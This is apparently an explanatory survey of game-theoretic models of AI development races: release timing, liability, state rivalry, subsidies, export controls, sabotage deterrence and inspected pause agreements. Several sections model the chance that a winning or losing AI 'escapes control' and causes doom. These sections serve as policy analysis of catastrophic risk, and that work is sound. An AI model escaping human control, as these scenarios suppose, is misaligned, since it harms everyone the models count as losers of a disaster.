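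Developers can avoid all danger by keeping pace with the safety threshold, but if they would advance at speed 1 when racing and the threshold advances at speed $g$, slowing down together lowers each developer's profit growth by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Here $\alpha$ is how quickly a developer's own progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ is how quickly its rival's progress lowers it. When the hazard from racing is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, they can't sustain a safe pace. When it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a developer would gain from slowing briefly even if its rival never slowed. Between these two values, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria.

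With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, safety advancing at half the racing speed and a constant hazard above the threshold, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine tenths of the racing speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at lower levels of risk because developers give up less growth when they slow to its pace. In the model, developers neither do this research nor pay for it.

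Hiding capabilities matters mainly when the risk is moderate, because developers can then keep a safe pace only if new models become public soon enough. When the risk is low, they race even without secrecy. When it is high, they can keep a safe pace no matter how long a rival can hide its progress.

### Releasing too early or too late

Developers must also decide when to release a system, and a release can provide information as well as profit. Choi and colleagues model this decision for two developers over two periods. A developer's system may be unsafe, and releasing it in the first period reveals whether it is. If it causes harm, the developer is held liable and withdraws it. A developer that waits can test its system instead, but the tests may miss a fault. The two systems may also share faults, since many AI products are built from a few similar models. If one developer releases a safe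 system in the first period and the other enters the market in the second, the early one keeps more than half of the market.

Suppose the chance that a system is unsafe is 20 percent, liability is 5 times the profit from serving the whole market for one period, and both periods count equally. Tests find every fault, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give these expected payoffs:

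| Early developer's later share | Both release early | One releases early alone | One waits while the other releases | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Both developers always do best if both wait, since they learn as much from testing as they would from a release. But with a share of 80 percent, each gains by releasing early whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. With 70 percent, each would release early only if it expected the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. With 60 percent, both wait.

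Premature release is more likely when the two systems are similar, because a developer whose own system is safe is then more likely to face a rival with a safe one, which makes an early hold on the market worth more. If the systems' faults were independent, a developer with a later share of 80 percent would get 0.47 from releasing early alone and 0.48 if both waited, so waiting would be an equilibrium.

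The opposite problem can arise when tests are poor and systems are alike, because each developer can learn from the other's release. Suppose the chance that a system is unsafe is 25 percent, tests find three quarters of unsafe systems, and an early developer later keeps 60 percent of the market. Each developer gets 0.125 if both release early and 0.10 if both wait. If only one releases early, it loses 0.05 and the other gets 0.30. So both wait, although both would do better if both released. But Choi and colleagues find that it is best for society if nobody releases early, provided the harm to society is large enough and the second period doesn't count for too much more than the first.

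Liability can correct the timing of a single developer. Let $D$ be the total harm from an unsafe system and $C$ the benefit of a safe one to consumers, both measured against a profit of 1 for the developer. The developer has the same preferences about timing as society if its liability is

$$L = \frac{D}{1+C}.$$

A safe system is worth $1 + C$ to society but only 1 to the developer, so charging the developer for the harm divided by $1 + C$ makes its payoff proportional to society's. If consumers gain as much as the developer does ($C = 1$), the developer should pay for half the harm. Paying for all of it would make the developer too cautious, because it would receive only half the benefit of success.

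With two developers, this rule aligns their joint profit with society's interest, but each still wants to gain at the other's expense. The liability of 5 in both examples would be correct if the harm were 10 and consumers gained as much as developers. Yet in the first example, developers with an 80 percent advantage still release too early, and liability would have to exceed 6.4 to make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of being early and making systems less similar. They concede that governments have few tools for this and may need direct rules on release, such as those in the EU's AI Act.

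The liability rule also depends on a court being able to trace the harm to a system and collect the money. In these examples, a developer would owe five times the profit from a whole market, and it might not have that much. The model also assumes that everyone learns by the end of the first period whether a released system was safe, so somebody would have to investigate the harm and publish the findings by then. And the developer must be able to withdraw the system, which it couldn't do if it had let anyone download a copy.

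### A disaster that nobody can escape by waiting

In Choi and colleagues' model, a developer that waits loses nothing if its rival's system turns out to be unsafe. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) describes a race between two states to deploy AGI in which waiting offers no such protection, because a failure by either state ruins both. The 2026 revision of the paper is titled *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

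Let $V$ be the value of safe AGI, $p$ the probability that it is safe, $D$ the loss that each state suffers if it is not, and $I$ the cost of deployment. The state that deploys first gets a share $1 - S$ of the value, and the follower gets $S$. They are equally well off when

$$(1-S)pV - (1-p)D - I = SpV - (1-p)D.$$

The expected loss from a disaster, $(1-p)D$, appears on both sides and cancels. Each state therefore prefers to go first whenever $V$ is greater than $I/[(1-2S)p]$, however large the disaster would be.

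Suppose the winner takes everything, the probability of safety is 80 percent, deployment costs 10 and a disaster causes each state a loss of 100. Going first is better than following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the expected payoff of going first is positive only if AGI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If AGI is worth 30, for example, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000 instead, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of values at which deployment has a negative expected payoff, but doesn't reduce either state's incentive to go first.

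This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Suppose that if one state holds back, the other deploys with probability $q$, and both get 0 if neither deploys. At a value of 30, a state that holds back expects to lose $20q$, so holding back is better than deploying if $q$ is below 30 percent. If the disaster costs 1,000, holding back is better if $q$ is below 93 percent. The size of the disaster cancels out of the comparison only when a state is certain that its rival will deploy anyway.

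In the revised paper, Tan defends this certainty by treating the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that is already under way. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins and a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan's race resembles Fudenberg and Koh's race without news, in which a developer that stops has no influence on its rival and racing is better than stopping at every level of hazard. Whether real developers are in this position is an empirical question. Tan points out that AI investment accelerated in the United States and China while experts were warning of catastrophe. That fits the theory, but it would also fit a race between people who did not believe the warnings.

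The loss from a disaster also stops cancelling out if a state thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of avoiding disaster at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. If a disaster means a loss of 100, the state believes that going first cuts the expected loss by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. It would go first even if AGI brought it no economic value. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium and finds similar reasoning in statements by the heads of several AI companies. A larger potential disaster then speeds up the race, because it makes the supposed difference in safety more valuable.

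Monitoring has mixed effects here too. Proof that a rival was years from deployment would let the leader take its time, but proof that the leader was about to deploy could push the follower to release an unsafe system first.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs through private liability or a shared prize. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the value would eliminate the suicide region. If the loss from disaster were 1,000, the guarantee would have to be nearly 49 percent. The 2025 draft's liability formula gives zero when the winner takes everything. This can't be right, because the draft's own thresholds imply that the leader needs an extra liability of $D$. The revision sets the liability at $2D$, the combined loss of both states.

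### Whether a smaller disaster would slow the race

Tan claims in the abstracts of both versions that "warning shots" will not deter the race. These are limited AI disasters, such as a financial crash caused by a trading system or a power failure that reaches hospitals, which some people expect to frighten developers and governments into cooperating. If an accident only convinces people that a full disaster would be worse than they thought, it raises $D$, which cancels. The 2025 draft makes an exception for an accident severe enough to bring in liability or a shared prize.

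That exception may cover most serious accidents. Users might leave, courts might award damages and legislators might pass new laws. An accident can also reveal that systems are less likely to be safe than developers believed, which raises the threshold for going first even if no institution responds. In the numerical example, none of the following changes is enough to stop a state from racing for a prize of 30, but together they are:

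| Effect of the accident | Value of AGI | Value above which going first is better | Race continues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Demand falls by a fifth | 24 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Estimated chance of safety falls to 70% | 30 | 14.3 | Yes |
| New liability of 30 for a disaster | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| All of these | 24 | 27.1 | No |

The claim that lesser disasters don't deter developers therefore holds only if law, demand and estimates of safety barely change. How much change it would take to deter them depends on the size of the prize. If AGI were worth 300 before the accident, deterrence would require a liability of more than 500 in addition to the same fall in demand and estimated safety.

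The new liability must also apply to both sides. Tan's competitors are sovereign states, and no existing court could collect such a sum from the United States or China. If an accident led only one of them to impose liability on its own developers, that country would wait until the value reached 27.1 in the last case, while the other would still prefer to go first at 14.3. The accident could speed up the race if each country blamed it on the other's carelessness and concluded that its own AGI had to come first.

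## State power: governments as rivals, funders and enforcers

The states in Tan's model can only race. Real governments can also fund developers, deny chips to a rival, take over a project at home, sabotage one abroad or enforce an agreement. These powers affect different parts of a race model, and the same power can speed up one race and slow another.

### When the rivals are governments

A government racing to develop AI has different payoffs from a company. It has reason to count harm to its own citizens, which a company's profits leave out, and this encourages it to put more effort into safety. But it also wants military and political power, and it may see losing that power to an enemy as far worse than a company sees losing customers, which encourages it to move faster.

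*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn how to build a dangerous technology. At any moment, each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by its level of enmity, as in Armstrong's model. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then deploy it safely.

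In this model, safety research can make disaster more likely. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back in equilibrium. The leader waits until it has mastered the technology, and if the laggard catches up first, both deploy only the weaker version. If research cuts the 21 percent to 16 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy the most powerful version at once. With the draft's other numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Safety research is more reliably useful when enmity is high, because states that would deploy the riskiest version anyway can't respond by taking more risk.

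Stafford and colleagues also qualify Armstrong's finding that a larger lead makes a race safer. A laggard with high enmity and a fairly capable technology may gamble on a version it barely understands, because it would lose by waiting. If it catches up, it can be more careful. A close race is therefore safer than a race with a desperate laggard, but more dangerous than one whose laggard is too weak, or not hostile enough, to gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also reports that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, though they were individuals playing a game, not governments.

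Models with two states leave out many possible entrants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Opponents of a pause often argue that the United States and China will each race regardless of what the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because either side could easily break out of it. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both and disputes their reasoning.

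In the post's model, winning with a safe AI is worth $W$, losing to a rival's safe AI costs $W$, and doom costs each side $D$. Doom happens if the winner loses control of its AI, which has probability $q$. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an equal chance of winning. With $W = 1$ and $D = 9$, one side's expected payoffs are:

| Chance of doom | Neither builds | It builds alone | Only its rival builds | Both build |
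|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 |

At 5 percent, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a side that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Both building is still an equilibrium, because −1.80 is better than −2.60, but both pausing is now an equilibrium as well. The change happens at

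$$q = \frac{W}{W + D},$$

which is 10 percent here. Ash's 50 percent would be the right threshold only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

One reader of the post replied that this might be so, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own purposes. The reader added that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing would have a personal reason to hurry. The post's author doubted that many government officials think this way.

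Cooperation in a stag hunt also requires trust, and the post concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part. With the payoffs in the table, a side should pause at a 20 percent chance of doom only if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will pause. At 12 percent, just above the threshold where restraint becomes possible, it must be at least 81 percent sure, which makes the agreement fragile.

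Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a different choice. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each decides only whether to accelerate at the expense of reducing risk. In this model, countries accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

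The post's payoffs can produce a prisoner's dilemma even when the danger is above the post's threshold. Suppose that an AI built slowly has a 5 percent chance of causing doom, that one built fast has an 11 percent chance, which is above the threshold, and that a country which accelerates alone is first 80 percent of the time. If both countries go slowly, each expects a payoff of −0.45. A country that accelerates alone expects −0.36, so both accelerate, and each then expects −0.99. Because AGI is coming anyway, a country that goes slowly avoids only the extra 6 percentage points of danger.

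The opposite happens if the loser's AI can also escape control, a possibility the post's author raises in the comments. If both AIs are equally and independently dangerous, and the danger from each is above about 11 percent, a side does better by pausing even when it knows its rival will build.

The dispute therefore depends largely on what restraint would mean. If both countries agree that nobody builds superintelligence, they have a safe outcome to protect, but if they agree only to build it more slowly, the prize can still be won. The dispute also depends on what leaders believe about the risk. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put it at 10 percent or more and that Sam Altman has called it "not zero", but none of them decides for a government. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but that doesn't show how likely he thinks it is.

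### Paying for the race

Government funding changes developers' costs or their prize, and its effect on pace and safety depends on the conditions attached. In the first section's two-developer table, a state contract worth more than 1, offered to any developer that is careful, would end the race. Offering the same contract to whichever developer was ahead would intensify the race. A grant to both regardless of their conduct would not change how either behaves.

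Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study cheaper computing power. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. These produce

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $p$ is performance, which raises the chance of winning, and $s$ is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power, $A$ and $B$ measure the developer's productivity, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

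If a developer doubles all its computing and keeps the same split, its odds of safety are multiplied by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. The chance of disaster therefore rises if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$ and falls if it is smaller. For example, if $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and the odds of safety start at 4 to 1, the chance of disaster goes from 20 percent to 17 percent when $\theta = 0.5$, and to 26 percent when $\theta = 2$. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing has the same effect, with the same threshold, when identical developers choose their own split.

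Nobody knows the value of $\theta$ for future systems. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly with size, but that is weak evidence about systems that could cause a catastrophe.

A government can also subsidise one developer. A moderate subsidy often makes the race more dangerous, but a very large one can reduce the risk of disaster to any level the government chooses. Rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend its subsidised computing on safety. This works only because the prize in the model is fixed. A developer that also earned more from better systems, or valued having them sooner, would keep spending on performance.

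Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful developer is reliably better than subsidising its rival only if the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and developers that lose the race can't cause disasters. When the developers differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, subsidising the less fearful one is often better. A lead reduces the pressure on that developer to neglect safety, and its more fearful rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. These findings come from numerical solutions at many test points, not proofs, and the model doesn't allow developers to enter or leave the race.

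*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that Beijing's city government gives companies that run large AI models 100 million yuan a year in computing subsidies. In the paper's model, such subsidies always benefit consumers, but the benefit exceeds the cost only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. The calculation doesn't include the risk of disaster.

### Limits at home and rivals abroad

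A government that owned every frontier project in the country, or bound them all with a common rule, would end the domestic race. By contrast, the cautious public developer in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues only competes with private ones. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if a country's developers acted together and had no foreign rival, they would put 0.06 percent of their computing into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. But at that pace, a foreign follower at full speed would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

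How much a country can slow down depends on how quickly its rival would catch up. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research at speed $a$ and by copying, which closes a share $\delta$ of the gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is $G$, the follower draws level after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months, as long as $a$ stays constant. Copying slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If copying is initially four times as fast as the follower's own research, a leader that is six months ahead can stop for about twelve months.

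The six- and twelve-month figures come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. Gan sets the speed of copying to match them. In the full model, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody has measured.

A leader can also slow down without stopping, and it keeps its lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the full model, this takes about 0.86 percent of the leader's computing. However, a leader at this minimum has almost no time to respond to anything the follower does.

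Gan simulates several domestic rules that bind the leader while the follower races without any. The simulation starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from one to the other in 18 months.

| Rule for the leader's developers | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger from both | Chance if both countries' danger lasts until they finish |
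|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research must use an older AI model | 87% | 97% |

The ceiling on monthly risk would reduce the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent if the leader had no rival, but with a rival, the ceiling makes catastrophe almost certain. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same level. The rule on older models has a similar effect. A pause at the start avoids this because the follower catches up at a lower and safer level.

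The simulated pause is so effective mainly because Gan assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI defensively. Without this assumption, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If it learned at the same rate, the pause would lower the chance to 62 percent even without the first assumption. If it kept its slower rate but also adopted half of what the leader learned, the pause would lower the chance to 47 percent. A country that restrains itself therefore has a strong interest in sharing its safety research with its rival.

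### Withholding chips or sharing discoveries

Export controls reduce a rival's computing power, which widens the gap between the leader and the rival and can give the leader more time for safety. In 2022, the United States tightened its restrictions on semiconductor exports to China. Its CHIPS and Science Act subsidised domestic factories and barred recipients from building new factories in China for the most advanced chips. Abraham and colleagues report that successive US administrations have combined export controls with investment restrictions, and that China and the European Union have begun similar programmes.

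Protecting algorithms from being copied may delay a rival more than restricting its access to chips. In Gan's simulations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, while halving the speed of copying extends it to 14.9 months. If the leader uses all the extra time to pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 24 percent with slower research growth and to 18 percent with slower copying. This comparison depends on the share of progress that comes from copying, which has not been measured. It also leaves out the cost of either policy and any response by the follower. China, for example, has invested heavily in making its own chips.

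*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes securing algorithms and data as well as chips. If frontier companies neither published nor leaked their methods, others would have to rely on the open-source community, which may be several months behind. Foreign intelligence services could still steal some secrets.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, considers the opposite policy, in which the leader gives some of its technology away. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power if they agree not to seek nuclear weapons. In the model, two states can fund research that leads to small discoveries and eventually to a decisive breakthrough. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes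 a new discovery, it shares an older one. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares its discoveries. With only one state doing research, there are fewer accidents, and the laggard can no longer bring the breakthrough forward. Sharing discoveries can work where regular payments would fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the bargain. If the laggard stopped in return for payments, it would fall further behind until the leader no longer needed to pay. The laggard would foresee this and refuse.

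A very large lead prevents a race only if ordinary discoveries are worth little. A distant laggard then gives up, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, even a distant laggard keeps doing research, and the bargain works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, where the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning, both states accept the bargain only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries because it is confident of winning.

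In this example, export controls that widened the gap from two to three would start a race, because the leader would no longer be willing to share and the laggard would go back to research. Higher stakes, however, can make a bargain possible at larger gaps, since the leader then has more to fear from losing.

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this success partly to civilian nuclear assistance and partly to military alliances. The comparison is less reassuring if civilian and dangerous AI rely on the same discoveries, because the leader would then have little it could safely share.

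### Sabotage and preventive attack

A government can also slow a rival by attacking its AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage the project of any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. In a race model, this threat acts as a penalty on speed. In the two-developer table, an expected loss of more than 1 from sabotage would make care the better choice.

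Sabotage encourages caution only if careful states can avoid it. If states sabotage every rival project they can reach, careful and fast states both suffer, so no state gains by slowing down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds something close to this in a one-shot game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

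Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps people cooperate by letting them punish a cheat later.

A decisive weapon can remove that protection. Suppose two states play the two-developer game every year, and each stays careful until the other goes fast. A state that cheats by going fast gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so cheating brings no net gain if the state values each year at least half as much as the one before. But suppose a year of cheating has a 50 percent chance of producing a weapon that lets the state keep the cheat's payoff of 4 every year from then on. Its later payoffs then average 3 a year, the same as if it had stayed careful. Cheating now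 gains it 1 in the first year and loses it nothing on average afterward, so no amount of patience would deter it.

In Root's last version of the game, risks such as misuse and misalignment accumulate for both countries, which can make cooperation possible again. This agrees with the LessWrong post, where pausing together becomes an equilibrium once the shared danger is large enough.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience would lower enmity in a race model by reducing what a state loses if its rival succeeds. A threat of attack leaves enmity high and may encourage the rival to hide its project.

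### Enforcing an agreement

An agreement between two countries to slow AI development can protect each from being overtaken, but it also gives each a chance to advance in secret. Gan studies whether inspections could deter such cheating during a pause in which both countries continue their safety research. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 0.6 if its rival does. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

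If inspectors have a chance $x$ of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth $3.2 - 2.2x$, so they need only a 32 percent chance to make cheating no better than complying. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation and will refuse inspections that cost it more than that.

In the model, enforcing the pause gets harder over time because both countries keep installing computing power, which doubles every six months. The visible gap between their AI systems doesn't change, but the later the trailing country cheats, the faster it can close that gap. Inspectors then have less time to catch it and must work more intensively.

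| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months inspectors can take to find a cheat | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

The countries will pay for inspections that detect cheating in 18 months on average, but not for faster ones. The agreement is therefore sustainable until month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research extends it to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these periods.

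The agreement lasts for less time when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. At the original cost of inspections, no agreement with such a follower is sustainable. Export controls could therefore help sustain an agreement by keeping the follower's computing power low, although they might also make the follower less willing to sign.

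These dates depend on invented payoffs and on an assumption about what counts as a successful breakout. Gan treats the follower as successful once it passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final level first, because its research is much faster. If a temporary lead did not benefit the follower, the follower would have little reason to cheat and the time limit would matter much less.

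Inspectors would also need something they could measure. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI hardware and preserve the concentration of the chip supply chain, so that they could restrain development later if necessary. It also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes an agreement that would limit computer code to 5 percent of an AI model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors could check the training data, but no test can currently establish the most an AI model can do.

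A pause is also harder to sustain when racing is very dangerous, because a country may not dare to restart the race. In the simulation, which assumes greater risks than Gan's main example, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than race. The follower can foresee this, so inspections don't deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat of resuming it credible, and the agreement is then sustainable until month 10.4. For the first six months, the two countries would need some other reason to trust each other.

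## Law: standards, liability, insurance and taxes

Even when two governments have agreed to a pause and can inspect it, each needs domestic laws that bind the developers in its country. Laws can also affect a race that no treaty covers, and each legal instrument changes a different part of a developer's payoff. A minimum standard rules out the least safe choices or makes them too expensive to be worthwhile. Liability subtracts damages, but only after harm has occurred and somebody has sued. Insurance replaces those uncertain damages with a premium that the developer pays in advance. A tax on harm subtracts an amount that the government sets, and a profit-sharing rule reduces the prize.

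### A weak standard on the wrong company

A company that builds a general-purpose model often sells access to other companies, which adapt it for uses such as medicine or customer service. A government can set a safety standard for the builder, the companies that adapt the model, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard for the adapting companies alone can make the final product less safe.

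In their model, a generalist first brings the technology to a safety level $g$. A specialist then raises it to a final level $f$. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest case, they split it equally, revenue equals $f$, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Their payoffs are

$$U_G = \tfrac{1}{2}f - g^2, \qquad U_S = \tfrac{1}{2}f - (f-g)^2.$$

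Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to safety whatever the generalist has done, because safety beyond that point costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist contributes 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is therefore 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. The generalist can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist will do so because its revenue of 0.20 still covers its cost of 0.16. The generalist earns 0.20 without spending anything, slightly more than before, and final safety falls to 0.4.

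| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a standard that applies only to the specialist backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower standard has no effect, because the generalist would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A higher standard raises safety, but the generalist does only enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The larger the generalist's share, the wider the range of standards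 that backfire.

A standard for both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row. Each wants the other to contribute more, but neither can rely on a promise. If the generalist raised its contribution to 0.5 without a rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25. The standard makes the promise binding, so the companies have a reason to ask for regulation even if they care only about profit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rivals in a race, whereas the companies here are business partners.

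### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a model where one provider sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. Safety here means fewer accidents. For example, a chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice, and each accident costs the agency money. The provider and the agencies can all reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

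The two models differ in how the downstream company responds when the upstream company contributes less. Laufer's specialist adds 0.25 however much the generalist contributes, so a generalist that contributes less normally loses revenue. A weak standard protects the generalist from that loss by making the specialist make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, each agency has a target for total safety and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. A standard therefore has no effect unless it is above that target, in which case it raises safety.

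Competition among the agencies pushes this target above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and it ignores their loss. With five agencies, services halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs that halve when the safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas put the target about 53 percent above that level. But adding competitors can lower the target, because each agency then sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. Going from two agencies to five lowers it by about 17 percent.

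The provider may invest too little in safety because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. As long as the agencies make up the difference, a small cut in the provider's safety work raises their costs but doesn't change final safety. Final safety is lower if the provider, which can train one model for everybody, would have exceeded the agencies' target had it received the full benefit. A subsidy for the provider's safety work could correct the underinvestment.

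Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce every standard perfectly. Excluding catastrophic risks matters a lot for frontier AI. Competition encourages safety in the model because an accident hurts the careless company and helps its rivals, but careful developers gain no such advantage from a disaster that destroys every developer's payoff.

### Liability beyond a company's assets

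Liability can make a developer take into account the harm it does to other people. For instance, Choi and colleagues propose a rule that sets damages so that a single developer releases its system when doing so is best for society. But a court can't collect more than the developer has.

Suppose a developer has assets of \$200 billion, and going fast adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cause \$1 trillion of harm. Going fast then raises the expected harm by \$10 billion, but it raises the developer's own expected loss by only \$2 billion, because the developer can lose no more than its assets. If going fast brings \$3 billion of extra profit, the developer goes fast, although it would not if it had to pay for all the harm. Its decision would be the same if the accident caused \$10 trillion of harm.

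Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay the damages it could owe. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed that such companies ignore any liability beyond their assets, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his point to companies that sell legal help from AI, many of which are young and have little money. Their customers would also need a lawyer to sue, and people often turn to AI because they can't afford one.

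The disaster in a race model reduces every developer's payoff to zero, so developers have nothing left to pay damages with, and there may be no court or claimant either. Tan's proposal to make a state liable for twice its own loss has the same problem if the disaster is bad enough. Liability can then deter developers only by making them pay for smaller accidents.

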